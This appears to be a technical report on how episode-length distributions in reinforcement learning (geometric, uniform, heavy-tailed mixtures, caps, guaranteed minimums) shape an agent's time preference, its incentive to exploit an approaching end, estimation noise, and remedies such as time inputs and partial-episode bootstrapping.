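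These rare long episodes supply a large part of the training data. Fewer than 3% of mixture episodes go beyond step 500, yet about 17% of the agent's steps come after that point. With geometric lengths, only 0.7% of steps do. The variance of the mixture is infinite, so the average length of even a large sample can be far from 100, depending on whether the sample includes a very long episode.

### Rising and falling hazards

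Reliability engineers classify machine lifetimes the same way. A part that wears out has an increasing hazard, so an old part is more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If some transistors in a batch have manufacturing defects, the batch has a decreasing hazard, because the defective ones fail early. Many products show both patterns, with a high risk at first, a long flat stretch and a rise at the end. Engineers call the expected remaining lifetime the mean residual life, and the last column of the table above gives the same quantity in steps.

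As in the three-step example, the hazard can rise even when the same share of all episodes ends after each step. If lengths are uniform from 1 to 199 steps, one episode in 199 ends after step 198, the same share as after step 1. But only two in 199 reach step 198, so the hazard there is 50%. With geometric lengths, the share falls from 1% after step 1 to 0.37% after step 100, while the hazard stays at 1%.

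If the hazard rises throughout an episode, the expected number of steps left falls. The chance of surviving each further step is lower from a later starting point, so every ratio S(h+k)/S(h) in the sum is lower. If the hazard falls throughout, the expected number of steps left rises by the same reasoning.

A shrinking mean residual life doesn't imply that the hazard rises at every step. For example, episodes of at most three steps could have hazards of 0.5, 0.4 and 1. An agent at step 3 has one step left, an agent at step 2 can expect 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6, and an agent at step 1 can expect 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.8. The expected number of steps left falls at each step, even though the hazard drops from step 1 to step 2.

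### Why surviving is good news in a mixture

Within any one episode in the mixture, the stopping probability is the same after step 500 as after step 1. The hazard across the whole mixture falls because episodes with high stopping probabilities tend to end first, leaving mostly those that drew a low probability.

As a smaller example, suppose that 50 risky episodes each have a 50% chance of ending after each step, and 50 safe ones each have a 10% chance. On average, 25 risky episodes and 5 safe ones end after step 1, so the hazard is 30%. The remaining 70 are 25 risky episodes and 45 safe ones. On average, 12.5 of the risky ones and 4.5 of the safe ones end after step 2, so the hazard is 17/70, or about 24%. The hazard is about 19% after step 3 and keeps falling towards 10%.

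An agent that doesn't know its episode's stopping probability, p, can reason in the same way. Before step 1, its belief about p is the Beta(2, 99) distribution, with a mean of 2/101. By Bayes' rule, each step it survives adds one to the second parameter, which makes low values of p more likely. At step h the belief is Beta(2, 98 + h), and its mean, 2/(100 + h), is the hazard in the table. The hazard of a mixture is therefore the agent's current estimate of p, and it falls because the agent learns about p as it survives.

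This depends on two features of the set-up. First, the agent can't see p. If it could, it would learn nothing more from elapsed time, and it would face ordinary geometric lengths, with a weight of (1 − p)^k on a reward k steps ahead. Second, p stays the same throughout the episode. If the program drew a new p after every step, surviving so far would not help the agent predict the next draw. The hazard would stay at the average of p, 2/101, and the lengths would be geometric with a mean of 50.5 steps.

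The gap between 50.5 and 100 arises because an episode with stopping probability p lasts 1/p steps on average. An episode with p = 0.2% lasts 500 steps on average, and one with p = 4% lasts 25, so the average length of the two is 262.5 steps. An episode with their average p, 2.1%, would last only about 48. A designer who knows only the average stopping probability will therefore underestimate the average length whenever the probabilities differ across tasks or users.

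*Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Distributions* describes how to check for such differences in data. The paper rewrites the beta-geometric distribution in terms of the average stopping probability and a second number, θ = 1/(α + β). When θ is zero, every episode has the same stopping probability and the lengths are geometric, so the check is whether the observed lengths are compatible with θ = 0. For the mixture here, θ is 1/101. This small value is enough to produce the heavy tail because the average stopping probability is only 2/101.

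### Does every non-geometric length warn of the end?

Only geometric lengths are memoryless, so under any other distribution an agent can infer something about the time remaining from the time elapsed. This doesn't necessarily let it tell when the end is near. In a mixture of geometric distributions, the hazard is highest at step 1 and then falls, so as the episode goes on, the agent should expect the end to be further off than it seemed at the start.

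*Analysis of Count Data by Transmuted Geometric Distribution* (2016) studies a family of distributions in which one parameter, α, determines whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. (This α is unrelated to the one in the Beta distribution.) When α is 0 or 1, the lengths are geometric, so the hazard is constant. The hazard falls when α is between 0 and 1 and rises when α is between −1 and 0, and in both cases it levels off.

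After y steps, the share of episodes still running is (1 − α)q^y + αq^(2y), where q is a number just below 1. If α is 0.5 and q is 0.99, this is an even mixture of episodes with a 1% chance of ending at each step and episodes with a 1.99% chance. The overall risk of ending starts at about 1.5% per step and falls toward 1% as the riskier episodes drop out. If α is −0.5, one of the weights is negative, so the formula no longer describes a mixture. The risk then starts at about 0.5% and rises toward 1%.

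Even in the rising case, an agent gets little warning that the episode is about to end. The hazard never exceeds 1%, so the expected number of steps left only falls from about 125 at the start to 100. In a uniform episode, an agent that can count knows at step 199 that the episode is ending. This difference matters most when an action brings immediate reward but later harm. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of games for testing how groups of agents behave, includes an orchard where a patch of apples never regrows once the last apple is gone. An agent alone there has no reason to take that apple until near the end of the episode.

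A falling hazard can matter early for the same reason. Behaviorist Book Club's *Dynamic probability of reinforcement for cooperation* includes the abstract of an experiment with people. Random endings significantly reduced cooperation only when the chance of termination fell over time and the expected length was two decisions.

### Geometric lengths with a hard maximum

Most designers can't let a geometric episode run indefinitely, so they set a maximum length. Suppose an episode has a chance p of ending after each step and stops at step L at the latest. The hazard is p through step L − 1 and 1 at step L. The cap doesn't change the survival function before step L.

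The hazard is constant until the cap at step L, but the weights on later rewards change well before then. A reward k steps ahead has its usual weight of (1 − p)^k if it would arrive by step L, and zero weight otherwise. With a cap of 200 steps, a reward 20 steps ahead has zero weight from step 181 on, and a reward 100 steps ahead has zero weight from step 101 on. The expected number of steps left falls from the first step, since each step brings the cap closer, so capped geometric lengths are not memoryless even while the hazard is constant.

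How much this matters depends on the share of episodes that reach the cap, which is (1 − p)^(L−1). With p = 0.01, a cap of 200 affects 13.5% of episodes and lowers the mean length from 100 steps to about 87. A cap of 1,000 affects only about 44 episodes in a million and lowers the mean by less than a hundredth of a step, so an agent would have little opportunity to learn anything about it.

The same cap affects the mixture more. It lowers the mean by about 9 steps, because very long episodes contribute so much to the mixture's average. It also makes the hazard, which had been falling, jump from about 0.2% at step 999 to 100% at step 1,000. A designer who wants heavy-tailed lengths but has a limited computing budget has to cap them, so the longest episodes will always end at a predictable step.

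### Random stopping after a guaranteed minimum

The opposite modification prevents the episode from ending during the first m steps. After each later step, the episode ends with probability p, so the hazard rises from 0 to p after step m and the mean length is m + 1/p. With m = 50 and p = 0.02, the mean is again 100.

For comparison, a cap of 200 steps combined with p = 0.008 also gives a mean of almost exactly 100. The two rules produce different patterns:

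| Step | Steps left, with a cap of 200 | Weight 20 steps ahead, with the cap | Steps left, with a minimum of 50 | Weight 20 steps ahead, with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 0.85 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 87.8 | 0.85 | 51 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 69.5 | 0.85 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 181 | 18.6 | 0 | 50 | 0.67 |

With the guaranteed minimum, elapsed time is informative only early in the episode. The weight on a reward 20 steps ahead is 1 up to step 31, falls to 0.67 by step 51 and stays there. From step 51 onwards the episode is memoryless, and the agent can't recognise any later step as the last. It therefore has a reason to become less patient as the protected period runs out, but no reason to change its patience after that.

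*Melting Pot 2.0* uses a rule of this type in Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. Each episode lasts at least 300 steps. After that, the game makes a random draw every 100 steps to decide whether to end it. Even after the minimum, the hazard is therefore zero except for a small spike at each draw. An agent that can count to 100 can predict that the episode will continue until the next draw, but not which draw will end it.

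The paper gives the chance of ending at each draw as 0.05%, which would make the average episode about 200,000 steps long. The figure was probably meant to be a probability of 0.05, or 5%. That would make the average about 2,300 steps, close to the 2,000-step episodes in the suite's berry-planting game. Because draws happen every 100 steps, a 5% chance per draw is also about 0.05% per step.

Either way, the random ending has little effect on how much these agents value later reward, because they also train with a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting alone reduces the weight of a reward 100 steps ahead to 0.37, and a 5% chance that the episode ends before then lowers it only to 0.35.

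A designer can also combine a minimum with a cap. The documentation page *the matrix prisoners dilemma repeated*, from an adaptation of Melting Pot, describes a game in which random endings begin only after a certain frame and any episode still running at step 5,000 stops there. The hazard is zero until that frame, then follows the random rule, and jumps to 1 at step 5,000. The page classes this final stop as a truncation, so a learning program should not treat the jump as a loss of later reward.

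## When does it pay to exploit the approaching end?

Suppose the walking robot can overdrive its motor once per episode. It gains one extra metre at that step, but the damaged motor then reduces its progress by c metres at every later step until the reset. If c is 0.1, overdriving increases the total distance only when fewer than ten steps remain afterwards. When the episode length is random, the robot can't tell how many steps remain, so it has to decide based on the hazard at the current and later steps.

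The following derivation is original to this report. It adapts the two-state problem of Pardo and colleagues, in which c is 1 and the episode length is fixed. It assumes that γ is 1, that overdriving does not affect when the episode ends, and that the robot knows the current step and the distribution of episode lengths.

### Now or one step later

Compare overdriving at step h with overdriving at step h + 1. With probability λ(h), the episode ends after step h. A robot that has already overdriven its motor then has its extra metre, and a robot that waited has nothing. With probability 1 − λ(h), the episode goes on and both robots get the extra metre. The only difference is that the earlier one loses c metres at step h + 1, since from step h + 2 onwards both lose the same amount. Acting now is therefore better by λ(h) − [1 − λ(h)]c metres, and is at least as good as acting one step later when

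λ(h) / [1 − λ(h)] ≥ c

The left-hand side is the odds that the episode ends after the current step. If c is 0.1, the odds must be at least 1 to 10, which means a hazard of at least 1/11, or about 9%.

This comparison doesn't show whether overdriving is worthwhile at all. That depends on m(h), the expected number of steps left, including the current one. Overdriving at step h yields 1 − c[m(h) − 1] metres on average, while never overdriving yields zero. At step 1, every distribution with a mean of 100 gives the same figure, 1 − 99c.

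A plan to overdrive at step h also fails if the episode ends before then. Averaged over all episodes, the plan is worth

W(h) = S(h) × {1 − c[m(h) − 1]}

The odds rule gives the sign of W(h) − W(h+1). If the hazard rises throughout the episode, W rises until the odds reach c and falls afterwards, so there is one best moment to act. If the hazard falls throughout, W can fall and then rise, but it can't peak in the middle. W also approaches zero for very late steps if the mean episode length is finite, as Mandal and colleagues require, so the best plan is either to act at step 1 or never to act.

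### The best step under each distribution

The table shows the best step for the four distributions with a mean of 100, at three levels of damage. The figures in brackets are the average gain in metres per episode.

| Lengths | c = 0.1 | c = 0.015 | c = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | step 100 (1.000) | step 100 (1.000) | step 100 (1.000) |
| Uniform on 1 to 199 | step 189 (0.028) | step 133 (0.170) | step 1 (0.505) |
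| Geometric, p = 0.01 | never (0) | never (0) | step 1 (0.505) |
| Mixture, Beta(2, 99) | never (0) | never (0) | step 1 (0.505) |

With a fixed length, the odds of the episode ending are zero until step 100, so the robot should wait until then to overdrive. It then gains the full metre in every episode and loses nothing to the damage. With c = 0.1, overdriving at any step after 90 still yields a net gain, so a robot that miscounts by a few steps can still exploit the limit, as trained agents have done.

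With uniform lengths, the odds at step h are 1/(199 − h), so the robot should overdrive once at most 1/c further steps are possible. For c = 0.1 that is step 189, when ten more steps are possible, though step 190 is equally good. At step 180, overdriving would already bring an average gain of 0.05 metres, but waiting until step 189 would bring an average of 0.275 metres, even though the episode ends before then in 45% of cases. The gain per episode is small because only 5.5% of episodes reach step 189, and those episodes last only five more steps on average.

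With geometric lengths, the odds are 1/99 at every step. If c is below 1/99, the robot should overdrive at once, because each step of delay risks losing the metre and brings the robot no closer to a known end. If c is above 1/99, it should never overdrive. At exactly 1/99, all plans are worth zero.

The mixture has the same dividing line at 1/99, but for a different reason. Its hazard starts at about 2%, twice the geometric rate, so the odds at step 1 are 2/99. When c is 0.015, these odds exceed c and the one-step rule favours acting now. But overdriving at step 1 loses 99 × 0.015 − 1 = 0.485 metres on average, and planning to overdrive at step 2 loses 0.490. The one-step rule compares only these two options. Overdriving at step 1 is the better of them, but the robot could avoid both losses by leaving the motor alone.

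In this example, the one-step rule favours immediate action until step 35, while the expected number of further steps grows from 99 to 133. With less damage per step, acting early is worthwhile, but only for a limited time. If c is 0.005, a robot that did not overdrive at step 1 can still expect a net gain from doing so until step 101. From step 103 on, it should expect a loss, because an episode that has lasted that long will probably last much longer.

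Mathematicians who study when to stop a process call this kind of comparison a one-stage look-ahead rule. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, explains that the rule is optimal for finite problems that are monotone, meaning that once the rule calls for stopping, it does so at every later stage. Problems without a last stage must also change little in value when cut off at a very late stage. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) traces the use of monotone problems to work by Chow and Robbins in the early 1960s. For the robot, "stopping" means overdriving the motor. Uniform lengths make the problem monotone because the odds only rise. The mixture doesn't, because the rule can call for overdriving at step 1 and waiting at step 100.

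### Caps and guaranteed minimums

Capping geometric lengths restores a best moment to act. Suppose p is 0.01, the cap is 200 steps and c is 0.1. The odds stay at 1/99 until step 199, so the robot waits. Step 200 is always the last, so the robot can overdrive its motor then without affecting any later steps. Since 13.5% of episodes reach the cap, the average gain is 0.135 metres per episode, about five times the gain under uniform lengths. With a cap of 1,000 steps, the same behaviour would gain only about 0.00004 metres per episode.

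A guaranteed minimum length has a similar effect. Under the earlier rule, an episode lasts at least 50 steps and then has a 2% chance of stopping at each step. During the first 50 steps, the robot can postpone the damage without risk. From step 51, the odds of stopping are 1/49, and delaying is no longer worthwhile. A robot with c = 0.015 therefore waits until step 51 to overdrive, for an average gain of 0.265 metres. Under geometric lengths with the same mean, it would never overdrive.

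### The temptation that geometric lengths leave in place

Geometric termination removes the reason to wait for a particular step, but it doesn't stop a short-sighted action from paying. If the robot can overdrive whenever it likes, it should do so at step 1 whenever

c ≤ p / (1 − p)

With a 1% stopping chance, the action is worth taking if it does at most about 0.01 metres of damage per step. The limit rises to 0.11 metres with a 10% chance and to one metre with a 50% chance. One metre is the penalty in the original problem of Pardo and colleagues. Shortening the average episode from 100 steps to 10 therefore makes an action with c = 0.1 worth taking at every step, although it was never worth taking in the longer episodes.

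Suppose someone then runs this robot for 1,000 steps without a reset. Overdriving at step 1 gained 0.1 metres on average in training, but in this longer run it gains one metre and loses 99.9. The robot overdrives immediately in both settings, so no change in its behaviour near a time limit could alert the designer.

The lunge, which gains two metres now and loses five later, gives another example. Under geometric lengths, the robot should lunge whenever it is upright if

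(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)⁵ < 2

Exploiting the approaching end is worthwhile when the stopping rate p is above about 29% per step, which means episodes average fewer than about 3.4 steps. Below that rate, the agent should always walk. An act whose penalty arrives within five steps is worthwhile only at a very high stopping rate, while an act with small but lasting penalties can be worthwhile at a much lower one.

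For overdriving to lower an agent's expected return, the mean episode length must be above 1 + 1/c steps, which is 1,001 steps for c = 0.001. A discount factor below 1 makes this harder for a designer to achieve, because it also reduces the weight of later damage. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, overdriving raises the expected return for c up to about 0.0203, compared with 0.0101 without discounting.

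### How often training reaches the late steps

The calculations so far assume a robot that knows its best policy. A learning robot has to discover that policy from the steps it visits, and it visits the late ones rarely. Out of 1,000 episodes, these numbers reach each step:

| Lengths | Step 100 | Step 190 | Step 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform on 1 to 199 | 503 | 50 | 0 |
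| Geometric, p = 0.01 | 370 | 150 | 7 |
| Mixture, Beta(2, 99) | 251 | 119 | 28 |

Uniform lengths give the robot the strongest reason to change its behaviour near step 190, but only 5% of episodes reach that step, compared with 15% for geometric lengths and 12% for the mixture. For c = 0.1, overdriving is the best choice from step 189 to step 199, but those steps make up only a third of one percent of all steps in uniform training.

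Exploration makes the shortage worse. Suppose the robot starts out overdriving at random, with a 1% chance at each step while it still can. About 55 in 1,000 uniform episodes reach step 189, but the robot has already damaged its motor in all but about eight of those 55. It would try overdriving between steps 189 and 199 about once in 2,000 episodes, or 200,000 steps. With a fixed length of 100, the same robot would try it at the last step in nearly four of every 1,000 episodes.

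A neural network that receives the step number as an input may need fewer trials, because it can generalise from step 180 to step 190. But most of its experience with overdriving comes from early steps, where the result is a large loss, so the network may wrongly avoid overdriving at late steps too. If an agent trained on uniform lengths doesn't exploit the end, it may therefore have had too little practice. An experimenter can check this by counting how often the agent reached the late steps with the option still open, and by training for longer.

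Rare visits also make estimates less precise. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024) derives the variance of a return estimated from runs of different lengths. Each step contributes the variance of its reward divided by the number of runs that reach it, and correlations between steps add further terms. If the reward is equally variable at every step, then after 1,000 episodes with uniform lengths, the standard error of the estimated average reward is about 4.5 times as large at step 190 as at step 1. At step 501, it is about 12 times as large as at step 1 with geometric lengths and 6 times with the mixture.

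Under the mixture, an agent should become more patient as the episode goes on. But only 2.8% of episodes go beyond step 500, so the agent may never learn to do this and may keep using whatever policy worked during the first hundred steps. This is less of a problem with geometric lengths, because an agent that ignores the step number can apply everything it learned from early steps when it reaches step 500, as long as it has met the same states before.

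A designer sometimes wants few late samples, for example when estimating a policy's discounted return from a fixed budget of simulated steps. Running every episode to full length samples the last step as often as the first, although discounting makes the last reward almost irrelevant. In *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023) study how to divide the budget among episodes of different lengths to make the estimate as precise as possible. They derive a schedule that puts more samples on early steps, and prove that its confidence interval is at most √2 times as wide as that of the best possible schedule under their bound.

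If the full length is long, the number of samples in Poiani and colleagues' schedule falls by a factor of about γ per step, nearly as it would under geometric stopping with p = 1 − γ. But they divide each reward by the number of runs that reached its step and then apply the discount γ explicitly, so the mix of lengths affects the precision of the estimate without changing the weight on later rewards. The estimate is unbiased only if at least one run goes the full length. When they built the schedule into an existing policy-learning algorithm, it could improve performance on control tasks. However, they judge a schedule by how precisely it estimates the discounted total, and a policy that goes wrong only at late steps hardly affects that total.

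### The price in noise

Researchers use geometric lengths partly because random stopping can replace discounting, which lets them estimate an infinite discounted return from finite runs. *Parameter Critic* (2020) calls this the "random horizon trick" and notes that the estimate is unbiased and has finite variance. A fixed cutoff omits any rewards that would come after it. With γ = 0.99, stopping every run at step 200 leaves out about 13% of the discounted return of a robot that walks at a steady pace.

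Even when the variance is finite, it can be very large. Fox and Glynn (1989), in *Simulating Discounted Costs*, analysed the same method in continuous time, with a discount rate a and runs that stop at an exponentially distributed time. As a becomes small, the variance per run grows like 1/a² with random stopping, but only like 1/a for the discounted sum. A long discounted run averages out chance variation in the rewards, but a randomly stopped run also varies in length.

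Suppose the robot covers an average of one metre per step, with a standard deviation of one metre, and the steps are independent. Discounting with γ = 0.99 gives a return with a mean of 100 and a variance of about 50. Stopping at random with p = 0.01 gives the same mean but a variance of 10,000. To estimate the mean with a standard error of one metre, an experimenter needs about 50 discounted runs or 10,000 randomly stopped ones. If each discounted run lasts 500 steps, which misses less than 1% of the return, the discounted runs take 25,000 steps in total and the randomly stopped runs take about a million.

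Fox and Glynn found smaller differences in a worked example of a queue. With a discount rate of 0.03 and a service time of 10, random stopping had a mean squared error of 0.37, compared with 0.045 for a fixed cutoff on the same computing budget. Random stopping had the lower error only when the discount rate was high, and the difference was small. If the budget keeps growing, random stopping eventually becomes more accurate, because a fixed cutoff has to move later and later to reduce its bias, so each run takes more computation.

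The noise also affects quantities other than the return, such as the expected number of steps, which the state-based method of Ribera Borrell and colleagues estimates by averaging episode lengths over a batch. With geometric lengths, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean, so a batch of 100 episodes gives an error of about 10%, whatever the stopping rate. The mixture has infinite variance, so its error can't be calculated this way.

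### Less noise with the same time preference

A designer can keep the implied discount of geometric lengths and still reduce the noise, by letting an explicit discount factor do some of the work. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, split the discount evenly between the two. They use random lengths to estimate the policy gradient in tasks that never end. Each update needs two random runs:

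1. The agent acts from the starting state and stops with probability 1 − γ per step. The state and action at which it stops are the ones the update will use. Early states come up more often, in the proportions that the discounted objective requires.
2. From there, a new run estimates the value of that action. It stops with probability 1 − √γ per step and multiplies later rewards by √γ per step. Together, the stopping and the discount give the intended factor of γ.

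An earlier version of the method used the full stopping probability in the second run and no discount, so a long enough run could produce an arbitrarily large estimate. The split puts an upper limit on the estimate, about 200 for γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1. Zhang and colleagues need this limit to prove that a modified version of the algorithm can escape saddle points, which are policies where the gradient is zero even though a better policy lies nearby.

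For a robot that walks exactly one metre per step, the split lowers the standard deviation of the return from 99.5 to about 57 metres. The average run doubles to about 200 steps, but the variance falls by a larger factor, so the robot needs about a third fewer steps in total for the same precision. The method still needs a lot of data, since each update requires two runs totalling about 300 steps on average. According to the paper, methods that learn a value function alongside the policy use data more efficiently but introduce some bias.

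In *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Expected Cumulative Discounted Cost*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2018) look for the distribution of random run lengths that gives their estimator the lowest variance for a given average amount of computation. The estimator divides each reward by the probability that the run lasts long enough to collect it, which cancels the discount that random stopping would otherwise add. For a broad class of randomly growing reward streams, the best distribution has a guaranteed minimum length followed by an exponential tail, if the limit on computation allows long enough runs.

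For a constant reward, a discount of 1% per step and an average run of 200 steps, the formula gives a minimum of 100 steps and a tail that averages another 100. During those first 100 steps, rewards lose 1% of their weight per step. After that, the weight stays constant and each step has a 1% chance of ending the run instead. The standard deviation for the walking robot is then about 36 metres, compared with 57 for the even split at the same average length. Cui and colleagues also find that a fixed cutoff, despite its bias, can be preferable when the computing budget is small and the experimenter cares enough about variance.

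With this use of a guaranteed minimum, the robot has no reason to wait for a particular step before overdriving. In the earlier example with a minimum of 50 steps, nothing reduced the weight of later damage during the protected period, so overdriving became attractive at step 51. Here the explicit discount reduces that weight during the protected period. A reward k steps ahead therefore has a weight of 0.99^k at every step, as it would under plain geometric lengths, and if overdriving is worthwhile at all, it is worthwhile from the first step.

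### Too few long episodes

Some tasks need long episodes. Suppose a charging station is more than 500 steps away. With p = 0.01, only 0.7% of episodes last long enough for the robot to reach it, even if it walks straight there, and a robot that explores along the way will reach it even less often. With the mixture, four times as many episodes are long enough, and the average length is the same. Lowering p to 0.002 would let 37% of episodes go beyond step 500, but the average episode would be five times as long.

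A guaranteed minimum of 500 steps would make every episode long enough to reach the charging station. But if the designer discounts rewards by 1% per step during the minimum, a reward at the station still has less than 1% of the weight it would have at step 1. The robot would see the station far more often but have just as little reason to prefer it to a small reward nearby, unless the designer also lowered the discount rate.

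## What if the agent cannot see the time, or the cutoff is not treated as an end?

To learn to overdrive its motor only at step 100, the walking robot must be able to tell which step it is on, and its learning algorithm must treat the reset as the end of all reward. If either condition fails, the best plans described so far no longer apply. An agent that can't tell the steps apart learns an average over them. An algorithm that adds an estimate of the reward lost at a cutoff gives the agent no reason to care about the cutoff. Pardo and colleagues studied both cases in 2018, and later work builds on their experiments.

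### Steps that look the same

In a ten-step episode with γ = 1, the value of the walking robot's upright posture falls from 10 at step 1 to 1 at step 10. A robot without a clock gets the same observation at all ten steps, so its value function can assign them only one value. This is called state aliasing, where situations that differ in an important way look identical to the agent.

The number it learns depends on the learning rule. If the robot averages the complete returns it collected from each step, it gets 5.5. Many algorithms instead update after every step, towards a target y that uses their own estimate for the next state, s′:

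y = r, if the episode ends after this step
y = r + γV(s′), otherwise

Using an estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. The target is 1 + V at nine of the ten steps and 1 at the tenth, so it averages 1 + 0.9V and the estimate settles at V = 10. Geometric lengths with a 10% chance of ending at each step would give the same value. The true hazard is zero before step 10 and 1 at step 10, but the robot without a clock learns as if it were 10% throughout.

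This apparent hazard depends on the agent's behaviour. As Pardo and colleagues point out, an agent that stays in its starting state for all T steps sees the episode end after one in T of its visits to that state, whereas an agent that leaves at once never sees an episode end there. The apparent hazard therefore changes as the policy changes during training, even if the time limit stays fixed.

An agent that cannot see the time also cannot follow some policies. In the two-state problem, the agent should jump at the last moment, but without a clock it can only jump with the same probability at every step. Pardo and colleagues conclude that it should stay put. This is right for episodes of three or more steps, but in a two-step episode the agent does better by jumping with probability 0.5 at each step, which earns 0.25 points on average.

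The robot with the fragile motor is in a similar position. If it doesn't randomise, it can only overdrive at step 1 or never. The value of overdriving at step 1 depends only on the mean length, so the shape of the distribution no longer matters. Randomising recovers a little of the lost gain. With c = 0.015 and a fixed length of 100, a robot that overdrives with a probability of 0.8% per step gains about 0.09 metres per episode, compared with 1 metre for a robot that can count steps.

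### Agents with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues tested the effect of a clock in a small grid with goals in two opposite corners, one worth 50 points and the other 20. The agent starts in a random cell and has three steps. It loses a point for each move but none for staying put. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each cell.

The agent without a clock always headed for the closest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. In the cells next to the goals, its value estimates settled at 49 and 19. For the other cells, Pardo and colleagues calculate that about a third of the updates come at the cutoff, so only two-thirds include the value of the next cell. With γ = 0.99, each extra step away from a goal multiplies the value by 0.66 and subtracts 1. A cell four steps from the larger goal gets a value of about 12, although no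 episode is long enough for the agent to reach the goal from there. An agent with a separate table for each time step learned to stay put in such cells.

The best policy in this task is to approach a goal that is at most three steps away and otherwise stay put, which doesn't require a clock. The failure came from the averaged updates, which spread value into cells that were out of reach. An agent that learns from complete returns avoids this, but it still can't solve tasks like the two-state problem, where the best action depends on the time.

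Another of their tasks, Queue of Cars, does require the agent to change its behaviour as time runs out. A driver is stuck behind a queue, nine slots from an exit, and gets a reward of 1 only for reaching it. Staying in the queue advances the car by one slot half the time. Overtaking advances it 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time, which ends the episode. If the exit is one slot away and ten steps are left, a driver who always stays in the queue has a 99.9% chance of reaching it, and one who always overtakes has an 89% chance. With one step left, the chances are 50% and 80%. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to switch between the two moves optimally. The agents without a clock learned a fixed mix of the two moves for each position, and the mix varied between random seeds.

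The largest experiment covered 19 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each. All agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together. The time-aware agents received the remaining time as one extra number. The limit was 1,000 steps in all but one task, where it was 50. With γ = 0.99, agents that couldn't see the time often did as well as the time-aware agents at first and then levelled off. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to robots getting better at not falling, so that more episodes reach the time limit and identical postures start to produce inconsistent returns. With γ = 1, the inconsistencies are larger, and training without the remaining time often failed completely.

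Hopper agents that could observe the time learned the dive when episodes were limited to 300 steps. The dive added some distance but would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. Agents that could not observe the time did not learn it, but they often performed worse in the rest of the episode. With γ = 1, some of them learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

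### Telling the time without a clock

An agent's policy can still depend on time after the clock is removed from its inputs. Pardo and colleagues note that other observations, such as the distance travelled, may be correlated with time. For example, a robot that always covers one metre per step and observes its position can work out how much time has passed. This is one reason they give for why agents without an explicit time input often do fairly well. Other possible reasons are that the limit is so long that agents rarely reach it, or that γ is low enough to make confusion about the remaining time unimportant.

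Memory can also replace a clock. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can in principle count steps. A transformer that receives the whole episode so far can count the steps in its input. An agent that receives only the last four observations can recognise the first few steps but cannot tell step 50 from step 90.

If the length is random, an agent that counts steps can learn only the hazard, but one that receives the true remaining time in every episode knows when the episode will end. With γ = 1, the robot would wait until the last step to overdrive its motor and gain the full metre, whether lengths were geometric, uniform or heavy-tailed. The distribution would affect only how much practice the robot got with each amount of remaining time.

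Researchers have studied whether trained agents keep time. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) borrowed a task from animal research, in which an agent must act on the time between two stimuli, and compared agents with and without a recurrent module. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) examines how one agent performs a similar task. But according to *Chronocooked* (2026), a benchmark for interval timing, it remains unclear whether agents develop an internal sense of time or rely on heuristics and cues in the environment. The benchmark adapts tasks that psychologists designed to rule out such cues. The paper proposes flexibility as a sign of real timing, because an agent that has learned to time intervals in general should need less training to adjust to a new one.

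A robot that infers the time from its position and one that counts steps could both dive at the end of an episode. Moving the starting point would change the step at which the first robot dives, but not the second. An experimenter can therefore learn more by placing an agent in the same state at different steps than by checking its list of inputs.

### Adding back the reward that was cut off

An agent's training may have a time limit although its task does not. Pardo and colleagues' remedy for this case is partial-episode bootstrapping. It changes one line of the update rule:

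y = r, if the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls
y = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a cutoff

When a cutoff is not treated as an end, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state, as if the episode went on. This cancels the discount implied by any length distribution. An episode at step h continues with probability 1 − λ(h), so without this correction the average target is r + γ[1 − λ(h)]V(s′). With the correction, the target is r + γV(s′) whether or not a cutoff follows, so it no longer depends on the hazard λ(h).

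The same holds for rewards further ahead. Of the episodes that reach step h, a share S(h+k)/S(h) last long enough to include a reward k steps later. In the rest, the estimate at the cutoff accounts for that reward. The two shares add up to 1, so the reward has a weight of γ^k. With uniform lengths from 1 to 199, a robot at step 170 collects a reward 20 steps ahead in only a third of cases, and the estimate accounts for it in the other two-thirds.

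With γ = 0.99, overdriving the motor is then worthwhile only if c is at most 1/99, at every step and under all four distributions. A robot with c = 0.1 never does it, even when every episode lasts 100 steps and it can count them. The agent learns the time preference the designer set through γ, whether episode lengths are fixed, uniform, geometric or heavy-tailed.

In the two-goal grid, the agent with this correction learned to go for the 50 points from every cell. The cell four steps away was worth about 44.6 points instead of 12, although the episodes still lasted only three steps. The agent learned the route in pieces, because other episodes started closer to the goal.

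Pardo and colleagues also trained a hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps, then let them run for up to a million steps. The corrected agents clearly outperformed agents with ordinary PPO, including those trained with the standard limit of 1,000 steps. In the cube-pushing task, agents trained for 50 steps at a time reached far more targets in 1,000 steps if their algorithm had the correction. The hopper that kept going for a million steps, or more than two hours of simulated time, had trained in episodes of 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds. With γ = 0.99, its effective horizon was 100 steps, so it was not planning two hours ahead. It had learned to stay in postures from which it could keep hopping, without learning that falling stops mattering at step 200.

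*Learning to Locomote* (2020) independently tested the correction on several simulated robots and also found significant improvements, particularly for a four-legged "ant" and for HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the others. According to the paper, researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it, which makes it hard to tell from a published result what time preference the training encouraged.

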